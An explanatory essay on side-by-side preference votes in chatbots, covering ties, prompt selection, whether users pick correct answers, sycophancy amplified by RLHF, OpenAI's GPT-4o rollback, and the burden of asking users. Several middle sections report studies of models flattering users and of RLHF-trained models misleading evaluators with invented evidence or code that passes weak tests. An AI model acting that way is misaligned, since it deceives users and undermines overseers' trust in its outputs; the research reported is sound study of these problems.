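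Comparisons between versions of a model are still useful, even though they produce more draws. People often see no difference between two versions, but when they see one, they tend to agree on which is better. When voters chose between related models, the stronger model won more often than the ratings implied. For example, the ratings implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes.

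*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an older study, used differences between two models' answers to try to reduce ties. It ranked requests by a measure based on the probabilities that each model gave to the words in its own answers, and annotators then judged the pairs of answers. Between two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, the top fifth of requests produced about 54% fewer ties than a random selection. Between two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, the same measure slightly increased ties, while an alternative measure reduced them by about 10%.

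The models in that experiment are long obsolete, and the benefit clearly depended on which pair was compared. Boubdir and colleagues recommend using the ranking to decide which requests to judge first when money is short. They advise against using it to exclude requests, because that could hide areas where models perform consistently.

### Which requests separate models?

Avoiding draws is only part of what a company wants from an evaluation. It also wants requests on which a better model reliably wins. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built an automatic test called Arena-Hard-Auto by looking for such requests among 200,000 from Arena. They had GPT-4 Turbo give each request one point for each of seven qualities:

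- a specific, well-defined output
- knowledge of a particular field
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- a need for technical accuracy
- a real-world application

They sorted the requests into about 4,000 topics, then discarded requests that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. They took two requests from each of 250 remaining topics. To check whether the score was useful, they also sampled 50 requests at each score from 0 to 7 and compared three pairs of models on them. The stronger model's advantage generally became clearer as the score rose.

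The main measure, separability, is the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto reached 87.4%, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an earlier test. Part of that difference must come from size, since Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 requests and MT-Bench used 160. A fairer comparison used two sets of 250 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Separability was 86.7% for the set selected by quality and 75.6% for the random set. The selected set also ranked the models much more like Arena did. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in these tests, so the results don't show that ordinary users would have noticed the same differences.

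These findings support choosing requests carefully, but the filter selects almost the opposite requests from those the proposed gate would select. Topics such as mathematical proofs scored highly, even though a proof is either valid or not, while "Flirty Texting Strategies", which depends heavily on taste, scored poorly. The wedding toast would earn points for creativity and real-world use but probably wouldn't reach 6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

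So a request with a single right answer can still separate models very well if it is hard enough that some of them get it wrong. The schools question and a difficult proof both count as single-answer requests, but only the schools question is likely to produce two equivalent answers. A gate meant to avoid equivalent answers would need to depend on difficulty as well as on whether there is a right answer.

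Predictions of individual votes show a similar pattern. In early 2024, an engineer trained a small model on about 30,000 Arena votes from 2023 to predict which of two language models a user would prefer. It predicted that weak models would do nearly as well as strong ones on "hello, how are you?" but fall well behind on a question about the Planck length. Giving the model the request raised its accuracy on decisive votes only from 75% to 76.2%, a gain too small to be sure of with 2,367 test votes.

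The request mattered much more in a study with far more data. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Their system takes a request and estimates a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models on that request. One version also estimates how likely the request is to produce a tie, before any model has answered it. On about 41,500 votes set aside for testing, using the request improved predictions several times as much as using the models' average scores had.

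The predicted gaps varied widely by subject. OpenAI's o1 was well ahead of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in maths but about level with it on some creative tasks. o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at suspenseful horror stories. These models are now old, so their particular rankings no longer matter. The pattern is still a problem for a simple version of the proposal, because some of the clearest differences between models were in maths, where many requests have a single answer.

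Two models can score about the same on creative tasks even when every user prefers one answer to the other, because opposite tastes can cancel out, as with the funny and solemn toasts. A company that wants to learn users' tastes could therefore reasonably choose different requests from one that wants to rank models.

### How many votes could a gate save?

Lee's analysis also raises an objection to choosing requests at all. Lee found that the types of request on Arena are mostly about equally useful for telling two models apart. In that case, no way of distributing votes can do much better than sampling types in proportion to how often they occur. Concentrating votes on the most informative types helps only when a few of them contain much of the signal.

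Lee's calculations leave out ties, though, and the gate is meant largely to avoid them. A rule of thumb from the paper can be used to estimate the benefit of avoiding ties. Detecting a difference between two models with 90% reliability takes about 2.63/d² decisive votes, where d is how far the better model's win rate is above 50%. A win rate of 56% (d = 0.06) therefore requires about 731 decisive votes.

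Suppose the better model wins 56% of decisive votes on ordinary requests, a fifth of all requests are highly objective, and the draw rates are 35% and 47%, as before. The table shows the total number of votes a company would need, including draws. These figures are only an illustration because the share of objective requests is invented.

| Requests shown to users | Decisive votes on objective requests | Total votes needed |
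|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | None | 1,120 |
| All requests | As informative as other votes | 1,170 |
| All requests | Random | 1,690 |

If people's choices on objective requests are as informative as their other choices, the gate saves only about 4% of the votes. If those choices are random, it saves about a third, because random votes pull the better model's win rate towards 50% and make the difference between the models harder to detect. The extra draws alone are therefore a weak reason for a gate. Its value depends mostly on how well people choose when they pick a winner.

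## When a question has a right answer, do people choose it?

People usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but less reliably when the wrong answer is well written, and in one experiment they did worse than chance. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2025, and companies have since replaced the models involved, so the models' error rates in these studies are out of date. The way people read and judge answers has probably changed much less.

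### Errors that readers miss

To find out what affects people's ratings, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd-workers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group to mark the faults in them. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

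A second experiment suggests that many people don't notice factual errors, though the raters may simply not have minded them. The researchers gave models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously or with authority, and again asked crowd-workers to mark factual errors. They then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

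| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd-workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors of the three, but the crowd-workers reported the fewest errors in them. The researchers told the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60p per pair of answers, so presumably many didn't bother. Chat users have even less incentive to check, since they earn nothing for it. The researchers concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias could explain the difference between 2% and 25%.

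These workers marked each answer separately. A preference comparison might make errors easier to notice, because a user who sees two different dates knows that at least one is wrong, but the user still has to work out which.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested that choice with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white. For each one, crowd-workers saw an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why, and another that defended it. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to choose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (The measure of difficulty was how likely Claude 2, then Anthropic's main model, thought the claim was to be true.)

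The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, also scored these pairs. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer only contradicted the user, with a line such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time.

The test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the researchers told a model to deceive people and kept the highest-scored of 4,096 attempts at each false answer. But it was also milder, because the voters had not stated the misconceptions themselves. The researchers also acknowledge that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true, so some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes.

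### Choosing an answer known to be false

Some people choose a false answer even when they have been told it is false. In one of four experiments in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events. The researchers told them in the instructions that ChatGPT admitted it might not know in one reply and gave false information in the other. People preferred the false reply in 69.6% of 355 choices.

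Another 80 people made the same kind of choice, then had to say whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and waited 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still preferred the false reply 68% of the time. The other two experiments compared an ordinary reply with a copy that had true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. People preferred the unmarked reply 60% of the time, but only 51% when they had to answer a question about it afterwards.

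It is hard to believe that two thirds of people with a real question would want a made-up answer. The participants had no use for the information, and many commented that the unmarked replies looked neater. When asked directly, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence. The experiments show that people asked "which do you prefer?" can judge on something other than accuracy, so a chat company that wants votes on accuracy would at least need to ask about it. They don't show people choosing falsehood over truth, because none of the pairs included a correct, informative answer.

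### When people can check

OpenAI tried to make facts easier to judge in *WebGPT*, the project that produced the question-and-answer comparisons mentioned earlier. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of its answers. Labellers could then check an answer against the quotations without doing their own research. They made about 21,500 comparisons, almost all on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their instructions stressed relevance, coherence and trustworthy references.

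The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on these comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. GPT-3 without the browser did worse on both measures. So training on comparisons is at least compatible with better accuracy. It is unclear how much of the gain came from letting labellers see sources, since the model could also read the web.

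Ordinary users seem to make less use of sources. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite what they find. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model to see which were associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

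Users therefore rewarded citations unrelated to the claim almost as much as relevant ones. These are correlations, though, and answers with many unrelated citations might also be more thorough. Users also liked longer answers, but the effect of length was less than half as strong on simple factual questions as it was overall, which is a little reassuring.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that votes can track accuracy. The researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's general contest with and without web search, hiding the citations so they couldn't sway voters. The two versions did about equally well over 544 votes, but users preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = 0.012). In a second test, on the site for search models, the version without search lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, and the difference was again clearest on factual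 questions.

Search surely makes factual answers more accurate on average, so users tended to prefer the more accurate answers even though they were shown no sources. However, Miroyan and colleagues attribute the preference to the precise figures, dates and names that search provides, and a reader can like precision without knowing whether it is correct. Draws were common in the first test on creative and analytical requests, perhaps because search changes little in such answers, and this qualifies the earlier findings on draws.

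Three experts then judged 100 of the Search Arena pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, while random votes would agree 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect taste, or something only the user knew about the request.

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, studied the same votes by scoring answers on nuggets, which are single facts that a good answer should contain. For each of about 5,100 requests, GPT-4.1 listed the nuggets, about a dozen on average, and checked how many each answer included. The answer with the clearly higher score counted as the winner.

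When users preferred one answer, that answer also won on nugget score about 54% of the time. This is moderate agreement, since scores could also tie and guessing would match about a third of the time. When score ties are excluded, agreement was about 70%. With ties included, agreement was highest on knowledge-heavy requests, at 56% to 59%, and lower on ambiguous ones. For example, one user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred the answer about cooking, but the answer about history and nutrition scored higher.

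This result may not show that people vote for correct answers to factual requests, because nuggets measure how much an answer includes, and the method has no independent check on whether it is true. GPT-4.1 compiled each list of nuggets partly from the two competing answers, so a false statement could get onto the list and earn credit. Agreement with users barely changed when the researchers removed the web pages and used only the answers. The safest conclusion is that people who ask for information prefer answers that contain more of it.

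Time and expertise probably help too, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Hosking and colleagues found many more errors than their crowd-workers did, but the researchers may have been more careful as well as more knowledgeable.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides a clearer case. The study used questions about passages several thousand words long. Groups of three to five people had established the right answers with no time limit. Another 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to read a model's argument for one of two options and decide which option was correct. They were wrong at least 40% of the time, even though they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computing and electronics, who had ten minutes and could run the code, did better at judging whether programs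 worked. They were wrong about 31% of the time on one model's programs and 46% on another's.

So people who can get these questions right with enough time often get them wrong in a hurry. The comparison is imperfect, because the reference answers combine several people's judgement and nobody was arguing with those people. But three minutes is a long time to ask of a chat user with a simple question, such as when school finishes.

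### What training does with mistaken votes

Random mistakes weaken the lesson that a model takes from votes. Mistakes that lean towards the wrong answer can reverse it. Suppose that 40% of users can check an answer, and that they choose the correct one 95% of the time. The other 60% go by how an answer sounds, and choose a fluent wrong answer 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The correct answer's share of the votes is then

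0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.56

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the correct one, ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. If everyone could check the answers, the gap would be ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The reward model still scores the correct answer higher, but by less than a tenth as much.

If only 20% of users can check, the correct answer gets 43% of the votes and its score is 0.28 lower than the wrong answer's. The wrong answer gets most of the votes whenever the share who can check is below about 31%. Collecting more votes would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. If the users who can't check guessed at random instead, the correct answer would always get more votes than the wrong one, with 68% in the first case.

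The next step is what the language model does with those scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for an idealised form of RLHF that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes, and is larger when the penalty is weaker. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the correct one by e^(β × gap). The table applies this to the invented users above, for a model that gave the correct answer 60% of the time before training.

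| Users who can check | Votes for the correct answer | Score gap | Correct after gentle training (β = 1) | Correct after strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 66% | 83% |
| 31% | 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 43% | −0.28 | 53% | 27% |

The outcome depends most on whether the majority of votes favor the right answer. In the last row, a fairly small majority for the wrong answer turns a model that was usually right into one that is usually wrong. Strong training also makes up for the poor votes in the second row, because most of them still favor the right answer.

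Shapira and colleagues were interested in a particular wrong answer, the one that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Real models can agree or disagree in many different ways, so the general result compares averages:

change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the chance that the model agreed before training, and M₁, M₀ and Z are the averages of e^(β × score) over agreeing answers, correcting answers and all answers, respectively. Sycophancy rises when M₁ is larger than M₀. If training is gentle, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. If training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if most score poorly.

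The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, so bad votes then do little damage unless the scores are very lopsided. The risk from this mechanism is therefore greatest on questions where the model corrects the user only some of the time, and small on the many easy questions that current models nearly always get right. A gate built to prevent this harm would need to account for the model's uncertainty as well as whether the question has a single answer.

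The bias in the scores can only come from votes between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and human votes do seem to favor agreement. In a separate part of their study, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparisons by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. Truthful answers had an advantage too, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

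Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or doubt the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

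On most prompts, the scores favoured correcting the user, and optimising for them made the model more truthful, so it is too simple to say that preference training teaches flattery. But the exceptions still made up 30% to 40% of prompts, which is a lot, and a developer can't tell from a single overall score which ones they are.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They prove that subtracting the right amount stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. The correction would require reliably detecting such answers during training, and they haven't tested it in practice.

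They also conjecture, again without testing it, that if people favour answers that match what they already believe, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, as happens in chat products. Users would then be unusually poor judges of replies that touch on their own misconceptions, even though they are the best judges of a toast they requested for their own sister. The crowd-workers who judged Sharma and colleagues' pairs were not defending beliefs of their own, so users who are could well do worse.

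### Models that learn to convince

Wen and colleagues tested how training a model on feedback affects people's judgement of its answers. They trained two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for the reading questions and one for programming, and had the same pool of evaluators judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators weren't told which answers were which, and none of them saw the same question twice. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on judgements of similar arguments made without a time limit. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how the evaluators checked code.

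| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two options were right less than half the time. They were making an effort, since they used their full three minutes both before and after, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the later programs.

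On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support those options. This raises a concern about WebGPT's approach, because a reader can confirm that a quotation is genuine and still be misled. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

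The first row comes closest here to directly testing the concern behind the proposal, since Arena's voters are casual users who vote on all kinds of request. The untimed judgements in the second row worked no better as a source of reward, so giving voters more time might not be enough if a model can exploit the reward model's errors. The programming result shows that a weak automatic check can cause the same problem as a weak human one. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

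Both models are now far behind the state of the art, and evaluators saw an argument for only one answer at a time. Seeing a rival argument beside it might have helped them notice some of the tricks, but the rival argument might also have been deceptive if both answers came from the same model.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a real product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. In the first of its two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published with the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and not thinking enough about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

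The second account, from 2 May, gives more detail. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

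OpenAI had combined the thumbs ratings with several other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users and launched the model.

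The added signal came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the episode isn't direct evidence of what happens when a company trains on side-by-side votes. OpenAI did look at such votes in the trial before launch, but didn't report their results separately. The votes didn't stop the launch, but they may have favoured the sycophantic model or been one mild signal among several.

OpenAI's remedies included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, testing for sycophancy before each launch, and being willing to block a launch based on testers' impressions. None involved sorting requests by type, and it isn't obvious that sorting would have helped. Much of the behaviour OpenAI described arose when people talked about their feelings and plans, where there is seldom a single right answer. If users weren't asked to vote on factual questions, they would still vote on those conversations,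 and those votes would make up a larger share of the total.

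## What does it cost to ask?

A preference comparison takes users' time and attention, and the company has to pay for a second answer. The comparison may also interrupt users' work, leave them unsure which answer to believe, or annoy them enough that they vote carelessly. Most of the public evidence on these drawbacks comes from complaints about chat products and from experiments on other kinds of interruption. The complaints, nearly all from OpenAI's forum, show how these drawbacks can arise but not how often they do.

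### Reading and checking

A user who asked for one answer has to read two. Suppose users make a million comparisons a day and each takes 20 seconds. That adds up to about 5,600 hours of users' time every day, equal to about 700 people each working eight hours. Both starting figures are invented, and 20 seconds may be too low. Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through only about 80 words in that time, so people who vote that quickly on longer answers are probably skimming.

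Reading a second answer sometimes helps the user. A user who asked for a toast might prefer the second version, or borrow a line from it. But the extra reading doesn't help when the two answers are nearly identical or both wrong. In *Stupid Feature*, a user complained that ChatGPT had often given two wrong answers and then required a choice between them.

Judging two answers to a factual question can take much longer than reading them, because the user has to find out which is right. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they respond to chatbots' mistakes. One said that fact-heavy work took more effort because they had to check whether links and cited papers were real. Another looked only at an answer's overall structure and called this "more of a gut check". So when a question has one right answer, asking for a comparison either takes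 the user a lot of effort or produces a vote that the company can't rely on.

The interface can make it harder to check answers before voting. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a programmer reported that clicking anywhere on an answer counted as a vote, so they couldn't copy the code and test it first. Another user could copy code, which suggests a bug. A third had the same problem as the programmer but found that both answers stayed in the conversation after the vote, so they could still be tested before continuing, though too late to inform the vote.

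### Doubt and the second answer

When two answers disagree, the user may trust neither. One person who replied to *Stupid Feature* had been asking ChatGPT to choose between options, and the two answers chose differently. Being indecisive, they reloaded the page and tried again, and once reached the hourly message limit.

Doubt can also be useful. A parent who sees two dates for the end of term learns that the chatbot is unreliable on this point and may check the school's website, whereas a single wrong date might have convinced them. But a product could warn the user about the disagreement without asking for a vote.

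The company's most direct cost is the computing needed to write the second answer. If it shows comparisons for 1% of replies, it has to generate only about 1% more replies. The cost grows with how often it asks and how much computing each answer takes, since a model that reasons for several minutes has to do so twice. The user may also have to wait. One ChatGPT comparison screen, quoted in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, included the message "Responses may take a moment to load."

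How often products ask is hard to establish. Google describes comparisons in AI Studio as occasional, but a user reported getting two answers "in almost every 5th answer" in a post on Google's developer forum, *Can someone please tell me how to stop*. At that rate, AI Studio would generate about 20% more replies. However, the person who replied to the post suggested checking that a separate feature, Compare Mode, was off, so the user may not have been seeing requests for votes.

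### Interrupting a task

One user wrote in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* that comparisons broke their concentration during research, brainstorming and story outlining. Laboratory experiments make this plausible, even for interruptions of a few seconds.

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat seven steps in the order given by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about the letters and digits on the screen. About every six steps, the students were interrupted and had to type a short string of characters. Interruptions that lasted 2.8 seconds on average doubled how often students then did the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. When students did choose the right step, they carried it out as accurately as before.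 The interruptions made them lose their place in the sequence but did not seem to affect their attention in general.

A chat user can find their place more easily than these students could, because the conversation stays on the screen, but they could still forget the follow-up question they were about to type. People may also adapt to interruptions. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, a more recent experiment, people who were interrupted more often made fewer errors of this kind on interrupted tasks, though still more than on uninterrupted ones.

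The harm an interruption does also depends on its timing. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, review studies in which interruptions between the parts of a task did less harm than those in the middle of a part. They also describe an experiment in which well-timed interruptions caused less annoyance and frustration but didn't help people resume their task any better. In their own experiment, 48 students did six short tasks in a fixed sequence. Interruptions before the third task caused more trouble than those before the second or fourth, so the gaps between tasks weren't equally good times to interrupt.

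Field studies of programmers show a similar pattern. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that made 229 unrequested suggestions over five days. The developers engaged with 52% of those that came just after they had committed finished work, but dismissed 62% of those that came just after they had turned down an edit by the AI. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of 398 unrequested offers of help, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Those assistants offered to improve the programmer's own code. A request for a vote offers users less, so they would probably respond to it less well.

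A comparison screen appears when the answer does, so a product has little room to wait for a good moment to show it. The product could ask at the end of a conversation, but *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) points out that satisfied users often leave without saying anything. Only 1.25% of the user messages it analysed contained positive feedback.

### Careless votes

Annoyed users can also make the data worse. The user who complained about broken concentration had to scroll sideways to read each answer on an iPad. When short of time, they skipped both answers or picked one at random. The user who posted *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* objected to testing ChatGPT for free and deleted the chat whenever a comparison appeared. Of these reactions, only picking at random adds false votes to the data. As the toast example showed, the share of information such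 votes remove is larger than their share of all votes.

Research on repeated questionnaires suggests that people can become more careless with practice. In *ecological momentary assessment*, people answer short questions about their mood or activities many times during their normal day. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 706 adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week. Their response times fell by 32%, mostly over the first nine prompts. Some of that must be harmless, since people answer familiar questions faster. But Stone and colleagues also cite a study in which extremely fast responses, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. They stress that many studies may not show this pattern.

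People seem to mind requests more when they get more of them. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people with chronic pain to answer 3, 6 or 12 questionnaires a day for two weeks. Those who received more found the study more of a burden. Chat users probably see far fewer requests, but unlike these participants, they didn't sign up for a study.

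Few users give feedback when it is optional. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 Google developers used the company's internal coding chatbot over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. *Feedback by Design* cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found written feedback in only 3.89%. These rates cover only feedback that users volunteered. No company appears to have published how often users answer, skip or abandon a side-by-side comparison, which would be good evidence of how much they mind being asked.

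Low response rates help explain why a company might interrupt users to ask which answer they prefer. It could instead learn from what users write anyway. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the last fix didn't work. About 8% of turns expressed something positive or negative, more than 13 times the share that received a thumbs rating. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of a sample. This method takes none of the user's time, but most of what it finds is dissatisfaction, and it can't show which of two acceptable answers someone would have preferred.

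### Sensitive conversations

The same iPad user was talking to ChatGPT late one night about end-of-life planning and their father's Alzheimer's disease when a comparison appeared. They found it "wildly inappropriate, tone-deaf, and emotionally jarring". They wanted OpenAI to stop showing comparisons in any conversation about trauma, death or psychological distress.

A gate that screens out only requests with a single right answer would still select a question about how to plan for a parent's decline. The best plan depends heavily on the family's values, and the user is the best judge of which reply helps. But interrupting to ask for a preference can hurt someone in that position, and a vote cast in distress may be a poor guide to what they would want later. The gate would therefore need a separate check for sensitivity.

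### When is a vote worth its cost?

Under decision theory, a system should ask when the expected benefit of the answer is greater than the cost of asking. Researchers at Microsoft worked out versions of this rule for software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking.

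Each choice has one value if the user wants the calendar and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, then

expected value of asking = p × (value of asking if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of asking if not wanted)

The same formula applies to acting and to doing nothing, and the program picks whichever option scores highest. As an invented example, suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not. In the same two cases, doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below 40%, ask when p is between 40% and 75%, and act when p is above 75%. An unnecessary question does more damage if the user is concentrating hard. If that lowers its value from 0.6 to 0.4, LookOut should ask only when p is between 50% and 67%.

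LookOut's question helps the user with the task at hand. A preference vote mostly improves later answers, so its value depends on how many of those there will be. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, included this in their rule:

value of asking = k × (expected gain per future use) − cost of asking now

Here k is the number of future uses the designer wants to count. Kapoor and Horvitz applied the rule to BusyBody, a program that occasionally interrupts people with a question to learn when they are too busy to be interrupted. Before each question, BusyBody calculates how its predictions would change after each possible answer, and adds up the results, weighted by the estimated probability of each answer. It asks the question when the total is zero or more.

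*Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) reports a two-week field study of four ways to decide when to ask. Kapoor and Horvitz analysed data from 37 of their colleagues, in groups of nine or ten.

| When BusyBody asked | Questions per day | Answered "busy" | Annoyance, from 1 to 10 | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 7.4 | 66% |
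| When its prediction was uncertain | 19.7 | 64% | 6.4 | 63% |
| When the value exceeded the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 6.2 | 71% |
| The same, but able to set aside old answers | 4.7 | 47% | 4.9 | 70% |

The last version asked less than a quarter as many questions as the random one, and its predictions were at least as accurate. It asked almost all of its questions in the first week. It could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the user's situation and restore them if they became relevant again. Every participant also received about two random questions an hour, which the researchers needed for testing, so even the least annoyed group was interrupted often.

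The groups were small, and the difference in annoyance between the last version and the other three was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Still, these results are the closest field evidence for the proposal's central idea, that a system can ask much less often without learning less. But weighing a question's value against its burden on the user did not by itself cut the number of questions very much (third row).

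For a chat product, the rule is to ask when the expected value of the vote is greater than the combined burden on the user and the product. The user is interrupted, has to read and check the answers, and may be left in doubt. The product uses more computing, may lose goodwill, and may harm later votes. The expected value can be negative if most users would choose the wrong answer.

### Who benefits from a vote?

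A company can at least roughly measure what comparisons require, by timing its users and pricing its computing. The benefit is much harder to measure because it is spread thinly over the many people who will use the product later. Suppose the 20 million seconds that users spent on comparisons in the earlier illustration improve a billion later replies. The benefit matches the time spent if each reply improves by an amount worth 0.02 seconds to its reader. That sounds easy to achieve, but nobody could measure a benefit so small or tell which votes had produced it.

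Even if the votes were worth collecting overall, some individual votes might not be. Later votes on similar requests add less, so the rule has to estimate how much one more vote would add to those the company already has.

Comparing two models takes much less of users' time. In the earlier illustration, a company needed between 1,120 and 1,690 votes to detect a modest difference between them. At 20 seconds per vote, users would spend a total of about 6 to 9.5 hours. A gate could save at most about three of those hours, so saving users' time is a weak reason to restrict an occasional evaluation. It is a stronger reason when a company collects votes continuously for training.

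The users who are asked also get little of the benefit. In the BusyBody study, 22 of 36 participants thought the effort of training the program would be worthwhile, but they were training it to protect themselves from interruptions. A chat user gets at most the better of two answers now and a slightly better model later. The company decides how often to ask but notices the burden on users mainly when they leave, complain or vote carelessly, so it might ask more often than is best for users as a whole.

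### Asking less and unusual preferences

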